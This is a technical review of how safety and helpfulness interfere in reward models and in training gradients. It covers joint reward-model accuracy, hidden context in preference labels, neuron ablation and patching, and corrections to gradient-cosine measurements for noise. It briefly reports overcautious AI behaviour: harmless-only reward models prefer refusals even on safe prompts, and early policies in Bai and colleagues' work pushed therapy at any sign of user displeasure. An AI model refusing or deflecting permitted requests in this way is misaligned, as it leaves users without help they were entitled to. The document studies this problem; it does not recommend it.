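Keeping safety and helpfulness apart during reinforcement learning requires a separate score for each. A single reward model trained on both kinds of comparison outputs only one score, and that score already reflects any conflict between the two aims. Tanwar and Atanasova measured the harm from this joint training in two families of small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, at three sizes each, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters.

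The mixed models trained on all 161,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF, while the helpful-only and harmless-only models each trained only on the matching part. Tanwar and Atanasova then tested all 54 models on 17 helpfulness tasks and 8 harmlessness tasks from three public benchmarks. In most of these tasks, the reward model has to give the better of two answers to a prompt the higher score, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

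### Where the mixed models fall short

These are the average accuracies, in percent, on six of the tasks:

| Task | Helpful-only | Harmless-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Hard (general instructions) | 95.6 | 15.9 | 94.2 |
| LLMBar Neighbor (the worse answer looks appealing) | 23.5 | 74.3 | 21.4 |
| Dangerous requests to refuse | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 |
| Do Not Answer (more requests to refuse) | 11.2 | 88.7 | 31.2 |
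| XSTest, unsafe prompts to refuse | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
| XSTest, safe prompts to answer | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |

The mixed models lost very little on helpfulness, averaging 50.3% over the 17 tasks compared with 51.3% for the helpful-only models. They lost more on harmlessness, averaging 60.6% compared with 70.8% for the harmless-only models. On dangerous requests, they scored 54 points lower than the harmless-only models.

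The harmless-only models are an odd standard, though, because they prefer a refusal for almost every prompt. Only the mixed models can usefully tell safe prompts from unsafe ones, averaging 75% across the two halves of XSTest, compared with 52% for the harmless-only models and 51% for the helpful-only models.

Tanwar and Atanasova also take the harmless-only models' high scores on tasks like LLMBar Neighbor as a sign that harmlessness training makes a reward model harder to deceive. This is doubtful, since the same models picked the worse answer in 84% of the AlpacaEval Hard pairs. A model that gave low scores to eager, polished answers would produce both results. If the harmless-only models do this, the mixed models' low scores on LLMBar Neighbor don't mean they lost a skill.

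Interference shrank sharply as model size increased in the SmolLM2 family. In the table below, the middle column gives each model's accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF comparisons of the kind it was trained on, and the last column gives its average over the eight harmlessness tasks.

| Base model | Validation: helpful-only / harmless-only / mixed | Harmlessness tasks: harmless-only / mixed |
|---|---|---|
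| SmolLM2-135M | 70.3 / 70.6 / 64.4 | 69.3 / 50.7 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 72.8 / 72.3 / 68.5 | 71.1 / 62.8 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 74.5 / 73.8 / 73.2 | 72.5 / 72.1 |
| GPT-2 small | 69.2 / 70.3 / 64.9 | 70.5 / 57.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3 / 72.0 / 68.2 | 71.0 / 61.9 |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1 / 72.1 / 64.7 | 70.5 / 58.9 |

GPT-2 large breaks the pattern, but its mixed runs also varied far more between random seeds than any other model's.

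SmolLM2-1.7B shows how averages can hide a conflict. The mixed model was right on 69.0% of the dangerous requests, compared with 99.7% for the harmless-only model, and on 41.2% of Do Not Answer, compared with 91.7%. Large gains on safe prompts, where the harmless-only model almost always preferred the refusal, offset these losses in the averages, which fell by only about a point for validation accuracy and hardly at all for harmlessness.

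Bai and colleagues had seen a similar effect of size in 2022, with reward models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Raising the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10 cut the smallest model's helpfulness accuracy by 7.4%, but the largest model's by only 1.5%. They also found that large reward models could learn to judge summaries as well without getting worse at judging helpfulness or harmlessness, so the problem isn't simply that a second task uses up the model's capacity.

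Some of the shortfall may come from the mix of training data. About 27% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF are for harmlessness, and Tanwar and Atanasova did not vary that share. A mixed model trained on more harmlessness data might have done better on dangerous requests and worse on helpfulness.

### The retention measure

Besides accuracy, Tanwar and Atanasova report *retention*. They take all the test items that at least one single-objective model got right, and compute the share that the mixed model also got right:

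$$\text{Retention}=\frac{|C_{HS}\cap(C_H\cup C_S)|}{|C_H\cup C_S|}$$

Here $C_H$, $C_S$ and $C_{HS}$ are the sets of items that the helpful-only, harmless-only and mixed models got right. Retention averaged 0.567 on helpfulness tasks and 0.623 on harmlessness tasks. It was high for general instructions and plain refusals but low for adversarial tasks. The paper interprets this as joint training keeping coarse behaviours and losing subtler ones.

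These retention figures measure little more than the mixed model's accuracy. If one single-objective model always preferred the refusal and the other never did, then for every pair, one of the two would be right. The union in the denominator would be the whole test, and retention would equal the mixed model's accuracy. The actual models come close to this. On XSTest's unsafe prompts, retention is 0.864 and accuracy is 0.861. On dangerous requests, they are 0.426 and 0.416.

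A retention of 1 would therefore require a nearly perfect score, which neither single-objective model achieves across safe and unsafe prompts. On LLMBar Neighbor, even an exact copy of the helpful-only model would have a retention of at most about 0.32 despite losing nothing to interference, so the separate accuracies are a better guide.

### Labels that contradict each other

One likely cause of the interference is that the labels depend on factors the reward model doesn't receive as input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such factors *hidden context*. In HH-RLHF, the model receives the prompt and the two answers, but not whether the worker was judging helpfulness or harmlessness.

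Bradley–Terry training provably ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen answers and a model flexible enough to assign any scores.

A dangerous prompt might have three answers: full instructions, a careful partial answer and a refusal. Workers judging helpfulness would rank them in that order, and workers judging harmlessness would rank them in reverse. If 73% of the labels are for helpfulness, as in HH-RLHF overall, the instructions win 73% of their comparisons, the partial answer 50% and the refusal 27%. A reward model trained on these labels scores the instructions highest no matter how much harm they could do, because each label records which answer was preferred but not by how much.

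The context in HH-RLHF is only partly hidden, however, because most of its harmlessness prompts are attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so a reward model can often infer from the prompt which standard applies. Bai and colleagues suggest that their models did something like this and that larger models did it better, which would explain why size helps.

Tanwar and Atanasova found that the mixed models' scores clustered closer to zero than the single-objective models' scores, even when the mixed models ranked two answers correctly. Contradictory labels would also explain this result. If a model can't detect which standard applies and the labels split 73 to 27, the loss is lowest when the two answers' scores differ by only about 1.0.

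Larger models don't always avoid this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on HH-RLHF, and helpfulness accuracy fell from 72.6% with helpful data alone to 68.2% with both kinds. That drop is larger than SmolLM2-1.7B's, perhaps because half of their comparisons were for harmlessness. They also tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpful-only model scored the harmful answer higher on 52.4% of them, the mixed model on 25.1%, and the harmless-only model on 3.7%.

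Their proposed test for hidden context needs no record of which standard each worker used. The reward model outputs a range of plausible scores for each answer instead of one, and $r^2$ is the share of total score variation due to differences between answers' average scores. In one version of the method, $r^2$ was 0.89 for helpful data, 0.77 for harmless data and 0.53 for both together. Judging answers by the bottom of their range also made the reward model more cautious. In another version, this cut the jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4% and left helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%.

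Ordinary labelling errors can also lower $r^2$, so a low value is a reason to look at the data rather than proof of a conflict. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the preferences in HH-RLHF are noisy. These noisy preferences can't all be random errors, because a model would then be expected to agree with at most about 61% of the labels, and SmolLM2-1.7B agreed with more than 73%. Some of this "noise" may well be one standard contradicting the other.

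### Removing neurons

To find where safety and helpfulness interact inside the network, Tanwar and Atanasova looked at *neurons*, the intermediate values computed in each layer's feed-forward network (MLP). For each single-objective model, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on that objective's data. Most of these neurons were in the late layers.

Tanwar and Atanasova first removed these neurons by setting their activations to zero. The harmless-only models lost about 12 points on harmlessness tasks and gained slightly on helpfulness tasks. The helpful-only models lost 7 points on helpfulness tasks and gained about 5 on harmlessness tasks. They conclude that each set of neurons supports its own objective and suppresses the other.

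The gains have a simpler explanation. Almost every average on the two-answer tasks moved towards 50%, as it would if damage made the models guess. The helpful-only models' accuracy rose from 11.5% to 27.5% on XSTest's unsafe prompts and fell from 91.4% to 70.1% on its safe prompts. A model that starts far below chance can improve just by guessing more often. Removing randomly chosen neurons had less effect, so the selected neurons clearly matter, but this doesn't show that they suppress the other objective.

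The next step was to compare the two sets. About 50% of the neurons overlapped, compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. The chance figure is this high because both sets are concentrated in the same late layers. (The paper defines overlap as the intersection divided by the union, but its statement that the shared neurons are under 5% of the total fits better if half of each set is shared.)

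Removing the shared neurons from the mixed models lowered scores by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Removing the neurons found only in the harmless set lowered them by 1.2 and 0.8 points respectively, and removing those found only in the helpful set lowered them by 0.0 and 0.8. The mixed models evidently depend on the shared neurons. But a neuron that is highly active on both kinds of data may be important for everything, and removing it would then do damage whether or not the objectives conflict.

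### Transplanting activations

The last experiment tests for conflict most directly. Tanwar and Atanasova ran the helpful-only model on the test items and copied the activations of its shared neurons into the mixed model, a technique called *patching*. They did the same with the harmless-only model. A task scored +1 if both patches moved the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect.

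| Neurons patched | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.50 | −0.039 |
| Random, for comparison | +0.375 | +0.088 |

On harmlessness tasks, the shared neurons seem to carry opposing signals. None of the eight tasks had a positive score, and with random neurons none had a negative one. Helpfulness tasks show no clear pattern, with individual scores ranging from −0.67 to +1.00 and an average close to zero. The score also counts small and large changes equally.

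Even the harmlessness result doesn't show that sharing neurons causes the mixed models' errors. The harmless-only model nearly always prefers a refusal and the helpful-only model nearly never does, so patching any neurons that help decide between refusing and answering would give opposite results. A reward model that handled every prompt correctly could also use such neurons, with one level of activation for dangerous prompts and another for safe ones. Conflict arises when the model can't distinguish dangerous prompts from safe ones. To test the causal claim, researchers would have to train a mixed model that keeps the two sets of neurons apart and check whether its shortfall disappears.

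### Larger models

The best evidence that the pattern extends beyond small reward models comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*. They studied generative models, using versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma with about 7 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each with DPO on the harmless part of HH-RLHF and another on the helpful part, then found the neurons whose activations had changed most. The two copies shared about 15,000 of these neurons.

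Copying the helpful model's activations on those neurons into the harmless model made all three more helpful and less safe. Copying in the other direction made all three safer and less helpful, though safety and helpfulness changed by different amounts. For Mistral, the harm score improved by 11.9 points and the helpfulness score fell by only 1.1, although the two scores come from different models and may not share a scale. Chen and colleagues did not train a model on both objectives, so their results show shared neurons with different settings but do not show interference. Because their training method could only rescale existing activations, it may have pushed both objectives onto the same neurons.

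Other studies disagree about how separate safety is, partly because they measure different things. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) searched five Llama and Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters for directions in weight space specific to safety. They took the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights, then fine-tuned the models on mathematics or on harmful answers. When they kept only the part of the update along those directions, it strengthened whichever behaviour the data taught, and did so more than the part along random directions. When they removed those directions from an update from training on both kinds of data, mathematical ability and harmfulness fell together. This supports the idea that safety shares machinery with other abilities, but two objectives don't necessarily compete over a direction that makes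 all learning more effective.

*NeuronTune* (2025) found a small overlap in Llama 3.1 8B, which seems to suggest the opposite. Only 64 to 104 neurons were in both its safety set and its general-usefulness set, depending on the selection threshold. But the overlap grew as either set grew, so the count means little without the overlap expected by chance for sets of the same sizes, such as the 30% that Tanwar and Atanasova report.

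The overlap between safety and usefulness also varies across parts of the network. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) found less overlap in the MLP layers of Llama 2 7B than in its attention layers, and *LED-Merging* (2025) found the same in Llama 3 8B models. Tanwar and Atanasova looked only at MLP neurons, so they may have missed where the overlap is greatest.

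*SafeSteer* (2026) offers the clearest case of separation between safety and helpfulness. After its safety training, the model's internal representations of 300 ordinary prompts overlapped almost entirely with the original model's. However, the comparison uses a two-dimensional summary of the last layer, and the two aims are unlikely to clash on ordinary prompts. A better test would use harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

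Evidence from larger reward models is limited. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examined two 8-billion-parameter reward models and found that the preference between two answers forms late in the network for both helpfulness and safety pairs, which fits the late-layer neurons in the small models. But a component's apparent contribution to the score did not predict the effect of intervening on it. The rank correlation was −0.26 in one model and close to zero in the other. Overlap between highly active neurons is therefore weak evidence unless an intervention supports it.

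One reward model can score well on both safety and helpfulness. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports 94.1% on the chat section of RewardBench, one of the three benchmarks above, and 89.7% on its safety section. The mixed SmolLM2-1.7B gets about 73% on the same kinds of safety prompts. Without single-objective versions of the stronger model, we can't tell whether training on one aim alone would have improved its score on that aim.

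### From reward model to policy

Tanwar and Atanasova found that, on dangerous requests, their mixed reward models scored the harmful answer higher about 58% of the time. Reinforcement learning with such a reward would probably encourage harmful answers whenever the language model produced them, but Tanwar and Atanasova did not use their reward models to train a language model.

Bai and colleagues ran into the opposite problem when they trained language models on a mixed reward. Some early versions recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores still had room to rise. Bai and colleagues think this happened because refusing is easier to learn than being helpful, and they partly fixed it by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement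 learning. Which way a policy errs therefore depends on the training prompts and on which behaviour earns reward most easily, as well as on the reward model's errors.

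## Measuring gradient conflict in language models

The neuron experiments tested for conflict inside trained reward models. Comparing the two objectives' gradients during training is more direct and takes only a few lines of code, but the result is harder to interpret because the gradient of a single batch is often mostly noise. Noise can hide a strong conflict or make two unrelated objectives appear to conflict at half of all steps.

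### Two probe batches and two backward passes

To measure conflict, a researcher sets aside a *probe batch* for each objective, made of examples the model never trains on. Every 50 steps, say, the software pauses training and does the following:

1. It computes the safety loss on the safety probe batch. A backward pass, the calculation that turns a loss into a gradient, then gives $g_s$.
2. It stores $g_s$, resets the gradient to zero and repeats the calculation for helpfulness, with the parameters unchanged.
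3. It computes the inner product and the two lengths, for each layer and for the whole model.
4. It discards both gradients and resumes training.

Ordinary joint training runs one backward pass on the total loss, so it never computes the safety and helpfulness gradients separately. If every measurement uses the same probe batches, a change in the cosine between the two gradients comes from the model rather than from a new draw of examples. The probe examples should be held out because a model's gradients shrink on examples it has already fitted.

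The ratio of the gradients' lengths, each multiplied by its effective weight, shows which objective dominates the step. It is also worth counting the layers with a negative cosine, because the cosine for the whole model is a weighted sum over layers $l$:

$$\cos(g_s,g_h)=\sum_l\frac{\|g_s^l\|\,\|g_h^l\|}{\|g_s\|\,\|g_h\|}\cos(g_s^l,g_h^l)$$

If a model had two layers with equal weights in this sum and cosines of −0.4 and 0.4, its overall cosine would be zero. The count has a different weakness, because it gives a layer with tiny gradients as much weight as one with large gradients.

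### Opposing each other or opposing the total

A conflict rate is hard to interpret without a definition of conflict. Two equally weighted gradients with a cosine of −0.3 conflict under the usual definition. They also conflict under PiKE's stricter definition if their lengths are 5 and 1, as in the worked example where the safety loss rose, but not if their lengths are equal.

Li and colleagues define conflict against the total, but their plots and theory compare pairs of tasks. They plot the cosine and also the inner product divided by the sum of the squared gradient lengths, a ratio that can't fall below −0.5. At a cosine of −0.3, this ratio is −0.15 when the lengths are equal and −0.06 when they are 5 and 1, so it is closer to zero in the unequal case, where safety gets worse. The ratio suits its purpose of guaranteeing progress on the total loss, but it detects hidden conflict poorly.

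### Conflict rates near one half

Two unrelated gradients in a space with millions of dimensions are almost perpendicular. Their cosine is close to zero and negative about half the time. A researcher should therefore expect a conflict rate of 40% or 50% from two unrelated objectives, or from two gradients that are nearly all noise.

*CORD* (2026) reports a rate of this kind for a different pair of objectives, reinforcement learning and distillation (learning to match another model's outputs), used together to train agents. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the cosine between the two gradients was negative in 1,322 of 2,741 mini-batches, or 48.2%. If the mini-batches were independent and negative and positive cosines were equally likely, a share at least this far from half would occur about one time in 16.

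The rate doesn't rule out conflict either, because the gradients could truly oppose each other at half of the steps and agree at the rest. A researcher could check by computing the cosine twice at the same step, using independent batches. Real conflict would usually give the same sign both times, while noise would give matching signs only half the time.

Measures of gradient conflict can be easy to overinterpret. In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) trained image classifiers to resist small malicious changes to their input. One loss rewarded correct labels, and another rewarded similar internal representations of the original and altered images. The cosine between their gradients fluctuated near zero, and over 40% of parameters were in conflict, which they interpret as a sign that neither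 loss was converging well. But about 50% of parameters would be in conflict by chance alone. They also found that one half of the second loss, when minimised alone, conflicted strongly with the first loss, which is stronger evidence.

### Correcting a cosine for noise

Write the gradient measured on a batch as the true gradient plus noise, so that $\hat g_s=g_s+\varepsilon_s$ and $\hat g_h=g_h+\varepsilon_h$. If the two batches are independent, the noise cancels out of the inner product on average:

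$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g_s\cdot\hat g_h]=g_s\cdot g_h$$

It does not cancel out of the lengths, because squared noise is always positive:

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g_s\|^2=\|g_s\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|\varepsilon_s\|^2$$

The measured cosine therefore has the right numerator and too large a denominator. Define the *reliability* of a gradient as the share of its squared length that is signal:

$$\rho_s=\frac{\|g_s\|^2}{\|g_s\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|\varepsilon_s\|^2}$$

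With the same definition for helpfulness, the measured cosine is roughly

$$\cos(\hat g_s,\hat g_h)\approx\sqrt{\rho_s\,\rho_h}\;\cos(g_s,g_h)$$

If both reliabilities are 0.04, a true cosine of −0.5 will be measured as −0.02. Averaging the cosine over hundreds of steps makes this estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to −0.5. Low reliability also lowers the conflict rate, the share of measured cosines that are negative. If they scatter around −0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the rate will be only about 75%, compared with 50% for unrelated objectives.

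The reliability is easy to estimate from two independent batches of safety examples. Their true gradients are the same and so have a cosine of 1, which means the measured cosine between their gradients is roughly $\rho_s$. Dividing the measured safety–helpfulness cosine by $\sqrt{\rho_s\rho_h}$ then gives an estimate of the true cosine. Statisticians use the same correction for correlations between imperfect tests. Wu and colleagues used a closely related method, taking the inner product of the gradients of two half-batches to remove noise from gradient lengths.

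Multiplying a gradient's measured length by the square root of its reliability corrects the length for noise. If both gradients have a measured length of 5, but the reliability is 0.64 for helpfulness and 0.04 for safety, their true lengths are about 4 and 1. The measured lengths were equal only because the safety gradient contained more noise.

Dividing by a small, uncertain number can produce large errors. If the measured cosine is −0.02 and the reliabilities are somewhere between 0.02 and 0.06, the true cosine could be anywhere from −1 to −0.33. It is better to average the inner products over many pairs of batches before dividing. Eight batches per objective give 64 pairs across objectives and 28 within each. The software doesn't have to store all 16 gradients, because the averages depend only on the sum of each objective's gradients and the length of each gradient.

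Larger batches also raise reliability, because noise variance is inversely proportional to batch size. If a batch of 32 examples has a reliability of 0.04, a batch of 768 would reach 0.5 and a batch of about 6,900 would reach 0.9.

The correction fails when both objectives use the same examples, as they do when two rewards score the same answers. The noise is then correlated, and it no longer cancels out of the inner product. With equal lengths and reliabilities, the measured cosine becomes

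$$\rho\cos(g_s,g_h)+(1-\rho)\,r$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two noise terms. At a reliability of 0.04, a true cosine of −0.5 and a noise correlation of 0.3 give a measured cosine of about +0.27. The solution is to take the safety gradient from one batch and the helpfulness gradient from another.

### Safety against a user's task

Most published measurements do not compare safety with helpfulness preferences. Many come from research on fine-tuning services, where a provider trains a model on a customer's data. The provider wants the model to learn the customer's task and still refuse harmful requests.

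*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the cosine between the gradients of the user's task and a safety loss while varying the share of harmful examples in the user's data. The default setup fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on 1,000 user examples. The harmless examples asked whether film reviews were positive or negative. The provider had 100 safety examples.

| Harmful share of the user's data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
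|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the safety gradient | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

The steady fall is better evidence than any single value because sampling noise would be unlikely to produce it. Mixing harmless and harmful examples should also produce roughly this pattern, since the user's gradient is a weighted average of the gradient from harmless examples, which is nearly perpendicular to the safety gradient, and the gradient from harmful examples, which opposes it.

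The last cosine, −0.16, is surprisingly small. With entirely harmful data, the user's examples teach the model to answer the kind of request that the safety examples teach it to refuse, so the two objectives are about as opposed as they could be. Noise may explain much of why the cosine is so small, since training used batches of only 10. If both reliabilities were 0.2, the true cosine would be −0.8. The table gives no spread or reliability, so this is a guess, but it is a good reason not to treat −0.16 as the true strength of the conflict.

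In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the same film-review task and found a negative cosine in "a large fraction" of steps, though they don't give a percentage. Their result may differ from the 0.02 for harmless data because their safety loss was more demanding. The model had to refuse harmful requests normally, refuse them again with its most safety-relevant neurons switched off, and keep the two sets of output probabilities similar.

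That loss could well conflict more with the user's task, but the two results are compatible even if it doesn't. If individual cosines averaged 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.05, about a third of them would be negative. "A large fraction" needs to be compared with the half that would be negative by chance.

### A map of attention heads

A cosine for a whole model could hide a conflict in a few of its parts. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for conflict in individual *attention heads*, the units that let a language model draw on earlier parts of a text. Their method, CAST, computes a safety gradient from 500 harmful prompts and a general-ability gradient from 500 MMLU questions. It uses only each head's query parameters, which help determine the earlier words the head draws on. They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B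 before any further safety training.

For each head, CAST turns the cosine into a conflict score of $(1-\cos)/2$. This is 0 for identical directions, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 1 for opposite ones. It then multiplies this score by a measure of sensitivity:

$$C=\frac{1-\cos(g_{\text{safe}},g_{\text{util}})}{2}\times e^{\,\tilde H_{\text{gen}}-\tilde H_{\text{safe}}}$$

Cai and colleagues calculated the two terms in the exponent by switching off one head at a time and recording how much general accuracy and the refusal rate changed. They then converted the changes to percentile ranks between 0 and 1. A head gets a high score if it matters a lot for general ability and little for refusal.

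The resulting maps show high scores concentrated in particular heads, but a head can score high without gradient conflict. The sensitivity factor can vary more than sevenfold, from 0.37 to 2.72. If the cosines lie between −0.2 and 0.2, the conflict factor varies only from 0.4 to 0.6, so sensitivity determines most of the ranking. A head with a cosine of +0.3 and a sensitivity of 2.2 scores 0.77, while one with a cosine of −0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.6 scores only 0.45.

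Noise is also a problem when a method ranks many attention heads, such as the 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B, because the most extreme cosines often have the largest errors. Building the map twice, from separate sets of prompts, would show whether the same heads rank highest both times.

The choice of prompts also limits what the map can show about over-refusal. Cai and colleagues left harmless prompts out of the safety set so that its gradient would reflect refusal alone. The multiple-choice questions in MMLU test knowledge, and few of them resemble dangerous requests. The map would therefore show little of the conflict over questions like the one about killing a Python process, where safety and helpfulness are most likely to clash.

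### Why conflict looked rare in pretraining

The PiKE paper reports that gradient conflict rarely occurs in large language models, but its evidence comes from pretraining models with at most a billion parameters, so the finding may not apply to joint safety training. Li and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on text in six languages and a 750-million-parameter model on six kinds of English text. The cosine between gradients from different languages seldom fell below −0.1, and the cosine between gradients from different kinds of English text was mostly positive.

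Gradients are less likely to conflict in pretraining, because every dataset uses the same loss and much of what a model learns from news articles also helps it predict books. English and German gradients aligned closely, as expected for related languages. Safety and helpfulness data, however, can train a model towards opposite behaviour on similar prompts.

The cosines started high and declined during training. Noise can't explain the high early values, because with independent batches it shrinks cosines towards zero. An average measured cosine of 0.6, for example, would require reliabilities of at least about 0.6 on average. The later decline may have happened because the model had less left to learn that was common to the datasets, or because the true gradients shrank until noise made up more of each measurement. In the second case, the cosines would move towards zero even if the true angles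 stayed the same, and a cosine that seldom fell below −0.1 would be weaker evidence against conflict.

### Safety against helpfulness

Two papers from 2026 measured the pair directly, and neither found much conflict.

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning with one reward for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They computed a separate gradient for each reward over all trainable parameters and compared four update rules, including a plain sum of the two gradients. With every rule, the average cosine between the two gradients at each step was positive through most of training. They recorded no conflicts with the plain sum.

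Unrelated gradients would have conflicted about half the time, so chance doesn't explain the absence of conflict. The meaning of the result is less clear, because both rewards scored the same answers. An answer that scored better on both pushed both gradients in the same direction, and noise shared by the two gradient estimates could keep their cosine positive even if the true gradients were opposed. The prompts also came from Alpaca, a set of mostly ordinary instructions for which a good answer usually scores well on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

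The gradients of two objectives can have a positive cosine even if the objectives often disagree about individual answers. In the GD²PO experiments, usefulness and harmlessness advantages disagreed in sign throughout training. If the two advantages are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3, their signs differ for about 40% of answers, but the gradients combined across answers can still have a positive cosine.

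Conflicts did appear late in training under two of the four rules, both of which make the longer gradient less dominant when the two gradients agree. The runs under these rules also earned higher rewards on both objectives. Conflicts may have appeared because they had already made more of the improvements that help both objectives. As a model nears the point where improving one objective means worsening the other, the two gradients have to point in opposite directions, so late conflict may be a sign that training has gone well.

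Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on one objective and then on the other, using LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices. During the second stage, they compared the current gradient with the first objective's gradient on a fixed reference batch. Their data came from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, a later dataset from the group behind BeaverTails. Accuracy in the table is the percentage of pairs on which the trained model gives the preferred answer a higher probability, relative to the rejected one, than the original model did, so 50% means no overall change.

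| Dataset and order | Average cosine in second stage | Accuracy on first objective, before and after second stage |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless then helpful | −0.004 | 67.0 / 61.4 |
| HH-RLHF, helpful then harmless | −0.007 | 66.1 / 55.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmless then helpful | −0.003 | 95.6 / 95.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpful then harmless | +0.028 | 67.3 / 57.4 |

Every cosine is close to zero, although accuracy on the first objective fell in three of the four runs. Bhandari and colleagues found little evidence that directly opposed gradients caused these drops in accuracy. They call this finding suggestive rather than causal because they measured only the LoRA parameters.

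Their control experiment weakens even that conclusion. They ran the same test on instruction-following and honesty, two objectives that help each other. Training on instruction-following alone raised honesty accuracy from 50% to 84.3%, and training on honesty alone raised instruction-following accuracy to 85.8%. The first objective also kept improving during the second stage. Yet the cosines were +0.004 and −0.001. Since the cosine was near zero even for two objectives that strongly support each other, a near-zero cosine can't rule out a conflict between two others.

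Low reliability would explain all of these readings. If both reliabilities were 0.014, the measured cosine of −0.007 on HH-RLHF would correspond to a true cosine of −0.5. Each average covers only five to eight measured steps, and every step in a run uses the same reference batch, so averaging does not remove that batch's noise.

Bhandari and colleagues also compared the direction of the second stage's movement with the LoRA parameters at the end of the first stage, and again found a cosine near zero. They treat this only as supporting evidence, but even as that it is very weak. LoRA adds matrices in pairs, and standard software initially fills one of each pair with random numbers and the other with zeros. For an adapter of this size, the random numbers alone have a length of about 48.9. After the first stage, the adapters had lengths of 48.8 to 49.4, so the comparison was mostly between the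 second stage's movement and the initial random numbers.

### Taking a trial step

A researcher can avoid the cosine by updating the model on one objective and reading the other's loss. Fifty and colleagues proposed this in 2021, in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, as a way to decide which tasks to train together. Their measure, *task affinity*, is the proportional fall in one task's loss after a step on another. For a safety step's effect on helpfulness, it is

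$$1-\frac{L_h(\theta-\eta g_s)}{L_h(\theta)}$$

A negative affinity means the safety step made helpfulness worse. For a small step, the change in the helpfulness loss is about $-\eta\,g_s\cdot g_h$, so the test measures the same inner product as before. But it also captures curvature and, if the researcher uses the real optimiser, momentum and rescaling. The software has to save the parameters and the optimiser's state before the step and restore them afterwards.

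Suppose the safety gradient has length 1, the helpfulness gradient has length 5, and the cosine between them is −0.3. With a step size of 0.01, a step on either objective raises the other's loss by 0.015, to first order. If the safety loss starts at 0.4 and the helpfulness loss at 0.9, the affinity is −0.038 for the effect of a helpfulness step on safety and −0.017 for the effect of a safety step on helpfulness. The affinities differ only because the starting losses differ, so it is better to report the raw changes in loss as well.

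Trial steps can also recover the cosine without the shrinkage that noise causes. Let $R$ be the average rise in one objective's loss after a step on the other, and let $F_s$ and $F_h$ be the average falls in each objective's loss after a step on its own data. If all the steps use the same $\eta$ and all the losses come from held-out examples, then

$$\cos(g_s,g_h)\approx-\frac{R}{\sqrt{F_s\,F_h}}$$

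In the example, $F_s$ is 0.01 and $F_h$ is 0.25, so the result is −0.015/0.05, or −0.3. Noise in a step is as likely to lower a held-out loss as to raise it, so to first order it averages out of all three quantities. Computing a loss needs no backward pass, so using thousands of held-out examples takes little compute.

Curvature complicates this, because a noisy step can raise both losses by moving the parameters a long way in a random direction. This effect can be large: at a reliability of 0.04, a batch gradient has 25 times the squared length of the true gradient. To correct for it, researchers can also take the same step backwards from the same starting point and use half the difference between the loss after the forward step and the loss after the backward step. The main curvature term cancels because it is the same in both directions.

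The first stage of Bhandari and colleagues' experiment serves as a much longer trial, of about 281 steps, and on HH-RLHF it gives a clearer result than their cosines. Training on harmlessness alone lowered helpfulness accuracy from 50% to 38.1%, and training on helpfulness alone lowered harmlessness accuracy to 41.1%. The harmlessness training also lowered the average helpfulness margin to −0.51. Because the DPO loss is convex in the margin, the average helpfulness loss must have risen from 0.69 at the start to at least 0.98. Over the whole run, the harmlessness updates therefore moved the model against the helpfulness objective.

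On PKU-SafeRLHF, by contrast, training on helpfulness alone raised accuracy on harmlessness to 73.5%, and training on harmlessness alone left accuracy on helpfulness almost unchanged, at 51.4%.

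## Whether gradient conflict predicts the final trade-off

A trial step shows whether training on one objective raises the other's loss at that moment. Methods that reduce gradient conflict make the stronger assumption that a run with less conflict will end with a better model. That doesn't necessarily follow, because thousands of later steps can reverse the increase in loss or add to it.

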